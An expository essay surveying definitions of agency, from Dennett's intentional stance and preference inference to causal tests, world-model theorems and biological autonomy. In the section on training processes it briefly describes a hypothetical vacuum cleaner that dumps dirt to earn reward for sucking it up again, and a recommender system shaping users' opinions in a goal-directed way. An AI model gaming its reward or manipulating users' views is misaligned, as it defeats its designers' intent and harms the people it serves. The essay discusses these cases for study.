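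A woman buys cigarettes every morning and tells her friends she wants to quit. Most people would say that she wants to quit and finds it hard. Spelling out that explanation requires specifying which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. A shorter explanation is that she wants to do exactly what she does, which is smoke and talk about quitting. What she tells her friends doesn't settle which explanation is right, because talking is also behaviour.

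Armstrong and Mindermann proved only part of this, that the odd pairs are among the simplest. Their proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because somebody could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the sensible account. They conjecture that sensible accounts are more complicated, and support this with evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and within one person over time. If there were a simple way to tell from the policy which actions were mistakes, one might expect people to agree more.

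People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Dennett's method and the agents-and-devices calculation both depend on such assumptions, since they treat an agent as rational or nearly so. The observer supplies these assumptions rather than learning them from the behaviour, though they may well be right.

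For predicting behaviour, it doesn't matter which pair is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the same result, compares the pairs to two physical theories with identical predictions. No data could change the theories' relative probability, and a physicist could use either. The choice does matter to somebody who wants to help the woman, because they should hide her cigarettes if one pair is right and buy her more if the other is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever a helper does, some reward function would make it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Behaviour alone can't rule that reward function out.

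### Really wanting something

The philosopher John Searle distinguished between having a mental state and behaving as if one had it. A thirsty man really wants water, but people who call a lawn thirsty only mean that it needs watering. Searle thought that if "as if" descriptions were enough to show that something has a mind, everything would have one, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way down.

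Dennett could reply that the water fails his test, as the lectern did, whereas knowing that the man is thirsty helps to predict what he will do. He could also ask what more we would explain by saying that the man really wants to drink. If two systems would behave identically in every situation, crediting only one with real desires doesn't improve anyone's predictions. Searle could accept this and answer that the man feels thirsty whether or not anyone is watching him or predicting what he will do.

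Searle and Dennett would also disagree about the smoker. Searle could say that she really wants one thing or the other even if her behaviour never shows which, while Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which she wants. Searle's answer seems more natural for a person, who can feel a craving. It is less helpful for a bacterium or a chess program, because it gives an observer no way to find out whether either really wants anything.

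*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) traces a similar dispute about machines back to the philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske, who held that a thermostat may behave in some ways like an agent without truly being one. The paper doesn't take a side, but argues that even if the sceptics are right, it is worth having a theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent.

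### Four choices an observer has to make

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem beyond goals. Abel and colleagues take four conditions from earlier work on living systems: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

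Some properties of a learning program, such as its best policy, can depend on where one draws the boundary between the program and its surroundings. One could draw it around the program's whole neural network, or around only the last few layers and treat everything before them as the outside world. The physicist Niels Bohr gave a similar example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, one could count the stick as part of them or as part of their surroundings.

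Kenton and colleagues use a causal model to decide which parts of a system act, roughly in the sense that a bird acts when it flaps its wings but a wall does not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. They acknowledge that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes.

To dismiss a goal that fits a system's behaviour as meaningless, an observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's requirement that talking about goals be useful. Without one, an observer could say that a rock's goal is to convince everybody that it is a rock. Similarly, a broken thermostat that is stuck at 20 degrees, however warm the room is, perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees".

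Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, AlphaGo's policy network adapts in the sense that it plays different moves in different positions, but once trained, it always responds to the same position in the same way.

Abel and colleagues say that this is a philosophical argument, not a proof, and leave an exact definition of a reference frame to later work. Their main claim, which covers any measurement of agency, is also stronger than the claims that support it. Those are only that the source of an action depends on the choice of variables in some cases, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. Some systems might therefore be classified the same way in every plausible frame. The stuck thermostat is a good candidate. An observer can credit it with a goal, but its output never changes, so it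 is hard to see what could count as adapting. Since an agent has to meet all four conditions, including being adaptive, the thermostat isn't an agent.

Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but a choice isn't arbitrary just because somebody has to make it. They mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing a frame, and say it is unclear which bases are defensible.

### Which beliefs and goals would be consistent?

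Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system avoids these problems. They argue that it is also hard to define what counts as a goal when searching a model's internal states, so methods that do this are no more objective than watching behaviour.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows exactly how a machine works inside. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which one has to act well without seeing the full state of the world.) They ask whether the observer can consistently read the machine's internal states as beliefs, whereas Dennett asks about predictions. Each internal state must stand for a set of probabilities about a hidden part of the world. When the machine receives an input, its new state must stand for the probabilities that Bayes' theorem requires. Its output must always be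 the best action, given those probabilities and some goal.

They give an example of a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. It takes action 1 if the number is below about 0.12, and action 2 otherwise. One can read the number as the machine's probability that the world is in condition A and not condition B. Suppose that the number is 0, so the machine is certain of B. It takes action 1, and according to the model that Biehl and Virgo attribute to it, the world then has an even chance of changing to A. The machine next receives a signal that comes up a fifth of the time in A and three fifths of the time in B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of A should now be

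(½ × ⅕) / (½ × ⅕ + ½ × ⅗) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25,

and the machine's own rule does change the number from 0 to 0.25.

Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent, not correct, so conditions A and B needn't exist. Somebody who wrongly thinks it is raining, for example, acts consistently by taking an umbrella. The goal needn't exist in the machine either, since it is only part of the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo therefore propose to call the machine and the interpretation together an agent, not the machine alone. They chose assumptions such as perfect Bayesian reasoning to make the definition precise, and don't claim that real organisms work this way.

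McGregor and colleagues start from how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, leaving out its internal states. They then ask which combinations of beliefs and goals are permissible. A combination is permissible if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in a world that matched its beliefs.

Their main result is that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some such combination. The left-turning program could believe that it has a 50% chance of winning a prize at each step, but that a single right turn would end its chances for good. If it turns left forever, it is certain to win eventually. If it turned right after three chances, its probability of winning would be only 1 − (½)³, or 7/8. Always turning left is therefore the only optimal policy. In the same way, a pocket calculator could believe that displaying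 anything but 4 in response to 2 + 2 would be a disaster. (A policy that picks actions at random can't be the only optimal one, because it mixes several deterministic policies that do just as well. It can still be one of many, for instance if nothing it does makes any difference.)

McGregor and colleagues call this a "no-go theorem" in a sense, because systems that are optimal for some goal have no distinctive behaviour that an observer could test for. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, they say that their work calls into question whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents, even in principle, as Orseau and colleagues try to do.

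McGregor and colleagues' result is less damaging to Orseau and colleagues than it sounds, because Orseau and colleagues compare a limited list of goals with mechanical rules rather than only asking whether some goal fits. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rank one permissible attribution above another, and that this leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea. They also doubt that anybody would gain much by explaining a real system through a belief that it must do exactly what it does. But their result shows that whether a system seems to have a goal, and which one, depends heavily on the observer's list of goals.

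They also show that an observer needs to know someone's goal to infer her beliefs from her choice, and her beliefs to infer her goal. In an adapted version of one of their examples, a game-show contestant wants to win at least one prize. She has a 90% chance of winning one in the first round. If she wins she goes to room X, and if she loses she goes to room Y, but nobody tells her which room she is in or whether she has won. Room X has another prize behind door A, and room Y has a prize behind door B. She should open door B, because if she is in X she already has a prize. An observer who assumed that she wanted as many prizes as possible would conclude that she thinks she is probably in Y, when she may know that she is probably in X.

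### Arbitrary, or relative like velocity?

A passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 km/h while the train travels at 100 km/h. Her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Neither speed is arbitrary, because anyone who measures her speed relative to the track will get 105 km/h, a rule converts one speed into the other, and everyone agrees on whether she reaches the buffet car.

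Agency may depend on a frame in this harmless way. *How Do Causes Depend on Us* distinguishes two kinds of dependence in causation that are also useful here. In the first, a statement is true or false only once the context fills in a hidden parameter. Velocity works like this, and so does an agent's boundary. "Is it an agent?" is an incomplete question until somebody says whether "it" includes the stick. In the second, the world contains several equally real properties, and facts about people explain why they care about one in particular. Adaptivity seems to be like this. Responding to inputs and learning from them are different properties, and whether AlphaGo's network has each of them doesn't depend on who is asking. People only choose which one to call adapting, just as they choose how high a hill must be to count as a mountain without making its height arbitrary.

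Jørgensen and colleagues provide evidence that treating a system as an agent can succeed or fail at predicting its behaviour. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. They compared these predictions with the assumption that pollution levels would stay the same.

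| How each country decides | Error from treating countries as agents |
| --- | --- |
| Voters pay for the effect of their votes on others (the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism) | 95% lower |
| The median vote wins | 89% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9% higher |

As with Dennett's stance, an observer can choose to treat a country as an agent under any of these systems, but has no control over how well this predicts what the country will do. The failure in the last row is weaker evidence than the two successes, because Jørgensen and colleagues had to train a neural network to find a connection between citizens' preferences and the country's, and a better method might have found one that theirs missed.

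They also prove a result that connects descriptions at different levels. They call an agent non-trivial if its policy would be different in some circumstances. Suppose that none of a system's parts would change its policy, whatever happened elsewhere. Then describing the parts as a single whole can't produce a non-trivial agent, as long as the new description preserves the differences between the whole's inputs. For example, a building full of stuck thermostats doesn't become an agent when we describe it as one heating system. The result shows that an observer can't create agency just by changing the level of description, although it isn't a general conversion rule like the one for speeds.

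The comparison with velocity works much less well for the question of which goal a system has. The sensible account of the smoker and its opposite predict exactly the same behaviour, so their predictions cannot favour either one. They differ on what would be good for her. To choose between them, one has to assume something about what people want, perhaps based on how people evolved or on one's own cravings. Anyone who thinks that an agent must choose its own goals also faces this problem, because they would have to know whether the woman's goal is to smoke or to quit before asking whether she chose it.

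## Must an agent adapt when its actions would have different effects?

Kenton and colleagues think of an agent as a system that acts for reasons, so it would act differently if it knew that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may stop the water so well that an observer could say this was its goal, but it isn't an agent by their definition because it would have sat there in the same way if the pipe had been wider.

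On this definition, agency depends on what a system would do, not only on what an observer has seen it do. Kenton and colleagues argue that calculations based only on observed behaviour, such as the one in *Agents and Devices*, have two problems.

Such calculations can lead people to attribute a goal to something whose behavior fits one only by luck. A clockwork toy whose gears happen to steer it by the shortest route through a maze might be a better example than the rock, since "it stays put" describes the rock at least as briefly as any goal does. Somebody watching the toy would have good evidence that it wanted to get out, but if a wall moved, the toy would drive straight into it.

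They also have little evidence to use when a system has few options. Suppose a mouse can only go left or right, and goes right every time. Under the assumptions of the grid-world experiment, "it has a habit of going right" and "it wants to be on the right" both give n right turns in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), so the odds between them stay even however long the observer watches.

### A mouse on ice

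Kenton and colleagues put a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese in one of the end squares. The mouse goes left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

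0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, so these chances are also the values of going right and left.

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of going right | Value of going left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
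| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that goes right to get cheese should start going left if the cheese is moved to the left, or if the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would keep turning right in both cases. An experimenter who made both changes at once couldn't tell the two mice apart, because going right would again be the better way to reach the cheese.

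The test is fair only if the mouse knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly so that it can learn from earlier rounds. If somebody moves the cheese just once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, the mouse will go the wrong way, but this doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

### Finding the decision and the goal

Kenton and colleagues turn this test into an algorithm that uses two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens in one round: which way the mouse goes, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which records how it comes about. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy, the mechanism for where it ends up is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

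The algorithm looks for mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether that one changes. The mouse's policy responds to how slippery the floor is and where the cheese is. The floor doesn't respond to anything, since ice is equally slippery wherever the cheese is. This suggests that the mouse, unlike the ice, is making a decision.

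Further experiments show what the decision is for. Suppose the experimenter starts handing out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice, so its position must have mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. The cheese doesn't lead to anything else in the model, so the algorithm labels it as the goal. The experimenter can also make the mouse's choice have no effect on where it ends up. If the mouse's policy still changed whenever the cheese moved, it wouldn't be changing for the sake of what the choice achieves, and the algorithm wouldn't label the choice as a decision.

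These experiments can distinguish a subgoal from a final goal, which maximum entropy goal-directedness couldn't do. If a student would stop revising for an exam once she learned that it no longer counted towards her degree, passing it was only a subgoal. A model that left out the degree would still label passing the exam as her final goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds exactly the right decisions and goals, but their proof relies on strong assumptions, such as that agents always choose the best policy and that the experimenter can change every mechanism. The proof also excludes agents who share a goal. If a person and a robot helper work towards the same outcome, the algorithm attributes all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake for later work to fix.

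The experiments don't solve the problem of the smoker either. A mouse that hated cheese and always did what it hated most would adapt in all the same ways as a mouse that wanted cheese. Kenton and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that agents are rational.

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose somebody replaces a heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is too cold, so the room will keep getting colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent.

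If a window were open, the heater would warm the room less and the thermostat would leave it on for longer. This wouldn't be the same kind of test, because the thermostat would still follow the same rule, and the definition requires a change of policy, not just of behaviour.

However, if the designers had known that the machine would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to do the opposite. So Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained with rewards (reinforcement learning), they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

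If an agent must adapt when its actions would have different effects, AlphaGo's trained policy network is not an agent, although Orseau and colleagues thought it was clearly better described as one. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep playing for more. Training under the new rules would have produced a different network.

It is less clear whose goals these are. The thermostat's designers do all the adapting, so the goal of a warm room seems naturally theirs. But they would be agents without the thermostat, and adding it changes little. Likewise, if a plumber had chosen the rock to block the pipe, she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and its selection together would pass the test. Almost any useful object is part of an agent in this sense. Judging the wider system to be an agent therefore shows where the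 adaptation comes from, but little about the object.

A training process can adapt a policy without anyone doing it by hand. The designers choose a reward function, and a program adjusts the policy until it earns more reward. The goal of the training process can differ from the designers' goal. Suppose training produced a vacuum cleaner that dumped its dirt to earn points for sucking it up again. A designer who wanted clean floors would change the reward function, while the training process would respond only to changes in how to earn points.

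The test can also reveal a goal that the designers were trying to avoid. Some researchers worry that recommender systems will push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. One proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, to try to remove its incentive to change people's opinions. But if engineers build that model from past clicks, its predictions already reflect how content changes people's opinions. If people had reacted differently, the predictions would have been different, and so would the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system could be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

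The test doesn't depend on who chose the goal, though somebody who thinks agents must choose their own goals might welcome its result for the thermostat. Suppose a thermostat had an extra rule to use the switch the other way round if the room keeps getting colder while the machine is on. It would adapt to the swapped heater without its designers' help and so pass the test, although they chose both its target temperature and the extra rule.

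The same question about creation processes arises with animals. A wasp that always responds to the same stimulus with the same routine might fail the test when considered alone, but evolution would have given it another routine if that one had stopped working. One response is that adaptation comes in degrees. In a blog post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. They borrow four categories from Dennett, for agents that adapt by evolution, experience, planning, or learning from others. They also propose measuring how well a system adapts and to how many kinds of change. They place a thermostat at the bottom of their scale, below a fish.

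### Does a language model with fixed weights adapt?

The verdict on the Go network need not apply to a language model, even though a language model's weights (the numbers that make it up) usually stay fixed while it works. Suppose a language-model agent is playing the mouse's game by typing "left" and "right", and reads a message that the two commands have swapped effects. If it swaps its commands too, it has adapted without any change to its weights.

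Whether the model's policy has changed depends on what counts as the policy. If it is the complete function from everything the model might read to everything it might write, reading a message can't change it, because the message is one of the function's inputs. But by this standard people would probably fail to adapt as well. Leaving chance aside, one could in principle write down a function from every sequence of experiences a woman might have to what she would do next, and nothing that happened to her would change it.

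Kenton and colleagues regard people as the clearest examples of agents, so they can't mean the policy in this sense. In their mouse experiment, the policy is the rule the mouse follows within a round, and it can change with what the mouse learned in earlier rounds. By the same standard, a language model passes if what it reads changes the rule it follows from then on. The thermostat fails under either interpretation, because it has no rule for responding to information that its heater now cools.

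In their post, MacDermott and colleagues put language models in Dennett's highest category because people can teach them things in the prompt and they learn a great deal from human writing during training. This classification isn't an experimental test. The Bun rewrite isn't a clean test either, because the copies of the model changed their code in response to compiler errors, but nobody changed how the compiler worked. In a proper test, researchers would change what a command does, tell the model, and see whether it changed its actions to reach the same outcome. A model might pass with swapped directions but fail with a less obvious change.

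### The giant lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. The machine finds one that matches the conversation so far and gives its next line. Block thought that the machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence it showed would be its programmers'.

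One could make a similar table for the mouse's game, with a row for every possible history and an entry for what a fast learner would do next. After a run of rounds with the cheese on the left, the entries would switch to "left". The table would pass every experiment that a real mouse passes, without predicting anything or comparing options. But with two possible observations per round, it would need more than 10³⁰ rows to cover a hundred rounds.

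Kenton and colleagues' definition can't exclude the table, because their test depends only on what a system does when its circumstances change. They could accept the table as an agent, or they could ask where it came from. Somebody or something must have worked out the right entries, and would have written different ones for a game with different rules.

In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. By an agent-like architecture he means roughly a model of the world, a goal, and a search for an action that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He doesn't think the lookup table is a direct counterexample. His longer version of the claim is that an agent-like architecture must exist in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention. The last option covers a program that prints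 every possible table, because finding the right one among them might take an agent.

Garrabrant doesn't consider the question well specified. The claim that agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like architecture would be true by definition if "agent-like behaviour" meant whatever only such an architecture can produce, and nearly trivial if anything that carries information about the environment counted as a world model.

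Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, discusses a theorem that would answer a version of this question. It would show that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, it very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Nobody had proved the theorem at the time. Altair, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to state such a theorem more precisely but does not yet reach a conjecture that anyone could prove.

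Altair suggests testing policies in a wide range of environments and keeping only the policies that do well. The range must be wide because a simple rule can succeed in a narrow one, as following the left-hand wall does in every maze that has no loops. Limiting the length of a policy's description could rule out lookup tables, since a short program can't contain 10³⁰ separate entries. It would have to get the same results more compactly, perhaps by modelling the environment and planning. Another option is to keep adding environments until no finite table can cover them all. Altair would be just as excited by a disproof, meaning a policy that does well almost everywhere without any agent-like structure.

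The answer matters for predicting what a system will do in new situations. *Behavior versus structure* points out that agent-like behaviour on some inputs needn't carry over to others. An observer would have more reason to expect it to carry over if the system produced it by planning towards a goal.

### What an adaptable agent has to know

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) partly answers this question. It proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of changes to its environment, without retraining, then the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes which things affect which, and how strongly, so one can use it to predict the effects of an intervention.

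A simpler game shows how one can get such knowledge out of a policy. The mouse now only has to guess which side the cheese is on, and gets a point if it is right. An observer doesn't know the probability q that the cheese is on the right. They tell the mouse that with probability m somebody will put the cheese on the left, and will otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − m)q, and a perfect guesser says "right" as long as this is more than ½. The observer raises m little by little. If the mouse switches to "left" when m passes 4/9, then

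q = ½ ÷ (1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

The observer has learned where the cheese usually is just from noting when the mouse changes its choice. Richens and Everitt use this idea in their proof to recover the probabilities of everything in the environment that affects how well the agent does, including things the agent never observes. They also recover which of these things cause which others.

They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. She can't make random decisions there and see who gets better. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

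The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, though the agent does know what has changed. If the agent does slightly worse than the best possible agent, the recovered model is only approximate and may leave out weak causal links. The proof also excludes tasks where the agent's action affects the outcome by changing the environment. It covers the guessing game but not the mouse on ice, whose choice affects where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction.

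An agent needs a full causal model only if it has to adapt to nearly everything. Passing Kenton and colleagues' test requires far less. The thermostat that can reverse its switch adapts to one change, and it only has to find out whether the machine heats or cools.

### Long goals and world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. A world model here is an estimate of how likely a given action in a given state is to lead to a given next state. The agent's actions can now change the environment, so the theorem covers cases like the mouse on ice.

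A goal in this theorem is a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in ten steps, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The agent receives the goal as an input. It counts as competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's effects don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

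Suppose an observer wants to know how often the mouse slips. They ask it to go right from the middle square a hundred times, and to press one of two buttons before it starts. The mouse wins with button A if it slips at most k times, and with button B if it slips more than k times. A mouse that slips a quarter of the time should press B for any k up to 24 and A from 25 upwards. The observer can therefore vary k and estimate the chance of slipping from the value at which the mouse switches buttons.

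If the true probability is P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.20 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.065 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. By contrast, an agent that is good only at achieving immediate results doesn't need a world model, because its policy needn't contain any information about these probabilities.

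Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose some of their actions at random and to agents that see only part of their environment. An agent that acts partly at random still can't avoid learning about its environment, although the model that one can recover from it is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

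These results are about the real environment, unlike the interpretations that Biehl and Virgo or McGregor and colleagues consider. An observer can find beliefs and goals to fit even a purely random policy, but Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the policy contains any knowledge. Their method recovers how often the ice really makes the mouse slip.

But the theorems don't settle Garrabrant's question. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A giant lookup table with a row for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem. An observer could query the table about buttons A and B and recover the chance of slipping, although the table has no separate model and does no planning. Excluding the table would still require something like Altair's limit on length.

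They also don't require an agent to have chosen its goals. In the 2025 theorem, the goals are instructions that someone else could supply. A system that could carry out any instruction, however long, would have to contain an accurate model of its world, even if it did nothing until somebody told it what to do.

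## Must an agent's goals serve its own survival?

A system could pass every test described so far even if its success or failure made no difference to it. If a thermostat fails, its owner gets cold but the thermostat isn't harmed, whereas a bacterium that stops finding food dies. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference decides whether something is an agent. On their view, an agent needn't choose its goals, just as a bacterium doesn't choose to need sugar, but they must be goals for the system itself and not only for its designer or an observer.

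In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. They use "goal" and "norm" interchangeably for simple systems. They hope nobody will dispute this description, and they draw three conditions from it: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

### Individuality

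An agent must make itself distinct from its surroundings. A pen, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Hans Jonas, who denied that a thermostat is truly an agent, held that a living thing has an identity of its own, while an artefact has only the identity people give it.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an observer always had to draw an agent's boundary, another observer would have to draw that observer's boundary, and so on forever. This shows at most that something must draw its own boundary, not that every agent must, since a person who has drawn her own could then draw a robot's.

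A cell draws its boundary by chemistry. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a simplified model of a protocell, a precursor of living cells, with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is the material of the membrane that encloses everything else. Each full round of the cycle turns one molecule of A and one of F into two of A, one of W and one of M. So the protocell makes more A and repairs its own membrane. If food enters through the membrane too fast, the protocell bursts, and if it enters too slowly, the cycle runs down.

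Barandiaran and colleagues count a process as part of the system if it depends on other processes in the network, helps to keep others going, and would run down by itself. The sugar in a pond affects a cell but would be there without the cell, so it belongs to the environment. Abel and colleagues, who use similar conditions to argue that agency depends on a reference frame, say that an observer has to choose the system's boundary, but the rule from Barandiaran and colleagues leaves the observer much less to choose, at least for cells.

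### Interactional asymmetry

An agent must also be the source of what it does, but "source" is hard to define. It can't be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. Statistics on whether the agent influences its environment or the reverse don't identify the source either. A woman who dives off a cliff into the sea is acting and a woman who falls off it isn't, but gravity dominates both descents and the two women move in much the same way for nearly the whole drop.

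Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker idea, that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They write this as

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

where S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each side changes in a way that depends on both. The asymmetry comes from the last equation: during some period T, the agent's own state changes p, which is one or more of the conditions in Q. The diver starts out standing on solid ground, and by moving her muscles she puts herself into free fall. The woman who slipped did nothing of the kind. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so an observer's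 choices come back in here.

### Normativity

A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aren't actions, because there is no standard by which they could succeed or fail. Barandiaran and colleagues require that this standard come from the system itself. A cell can fail to repair its membrane, and then it stops existing, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The cell therefore ought to repair its membrane, in a non-moral sense that doesn't depend on an observer.

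A sceptic could reply that a dissolved cell has merely changed, like a melted ice cube, and that only people call this a failure. The best answer is probably that an ice cube in a freezer lasts without doing anything, while a cell lasts only because of what it does.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Makes itself distinct? | Source of the interaction? | Follows or meets its own norm? | Agent? |
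| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They then combine the conditions to define an agent as an autonomous organisation (a self-sustaining network of the kind found in a cell) that regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

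### A bacterium and a thermostat

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella. When they turn one way it swims fairly straight, and when they turn the other way it tumbles and faces a random new direction. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its position in space. It gets only a series of readings that rise or fall, and it tumbles less often while they are rising.

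A bacterium can reach sugar by swimming for longer between tumbles when the sugar around it is increasing. Suppose that a bacterium in a narrow tube swims for two seconds between tumbles when the sugar is increasing and for one second when it is decreasing, and that each tumble leaves it equally likely to face either way. It will spend two thirds of its swimming time heading towards the sugar. The sugar fuels the reactions that repair its membrane and turn its flagella, so swimming helps to maintain the bacterium.

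Barandiaran and colleagues don't discuss thermostats, but their conditions clearly rule them out as agents. A thermostat has some claim to interactional asymmetry, because it changes the room's conditions by switching on the heater. But its switch and thermometer don't keep each other in existence, and each would last for years without the other. The temperature it maintains benefits its owner, not the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for instance by optimising a function somebody else has fixed, shouldn't count as a model of agency.

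A bacterium's survival can depend on what controls its swimming. Suppose somebody adds a useless chemical that sets off its sugar sensors. If the sensors alone control the flagella, the bacterium will swim towards the chemical and starve. If the flagella respond instead to how well its metabolism is running, the chemical won't attract it. Barandiaran and colleagues chose a metabolism-dependent bacterium for their table, but they leave open how to treat reflexes, which help an organism but run independently of the rest of it. The metabolism-dependent bacterium also comes closer to passing Kenton and colleagues' test, because it responds to what its swimming achieves.

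A system can also meet one definition but not the other. The thermostat that can reverse its switch passes Kenton and colleagues' test, but its own survival doesn't depend on what it does.

### Biological autonomy

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have developed related ideas into a theory of biological autonomy. Its central idea is organisational closure, in which the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another. A heart pumps the blood that feeds the other organs, and they keep the heart alive. One can therefore say what a heart is for without mentioning a designer. The organism's purpose is to keep this organisation going, and agency is the part of that work that deals with the outside world. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium, a plant growing towards the light and a rabbit looking for food are all agents in this sense.

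Closure alone isn't enough for autonomy. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) explains Di Paolo's distinction between producing oneself and being adaptive. A system might produce itself well in constant surroundings but be unable to compensate if they got worse. Moreno and Mossio therefore reserve "autonomous" for systems that can also adjust how they work and behave to survive such changes. On their account agency is a biological phenomenon, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues use living things only as their clearest example.

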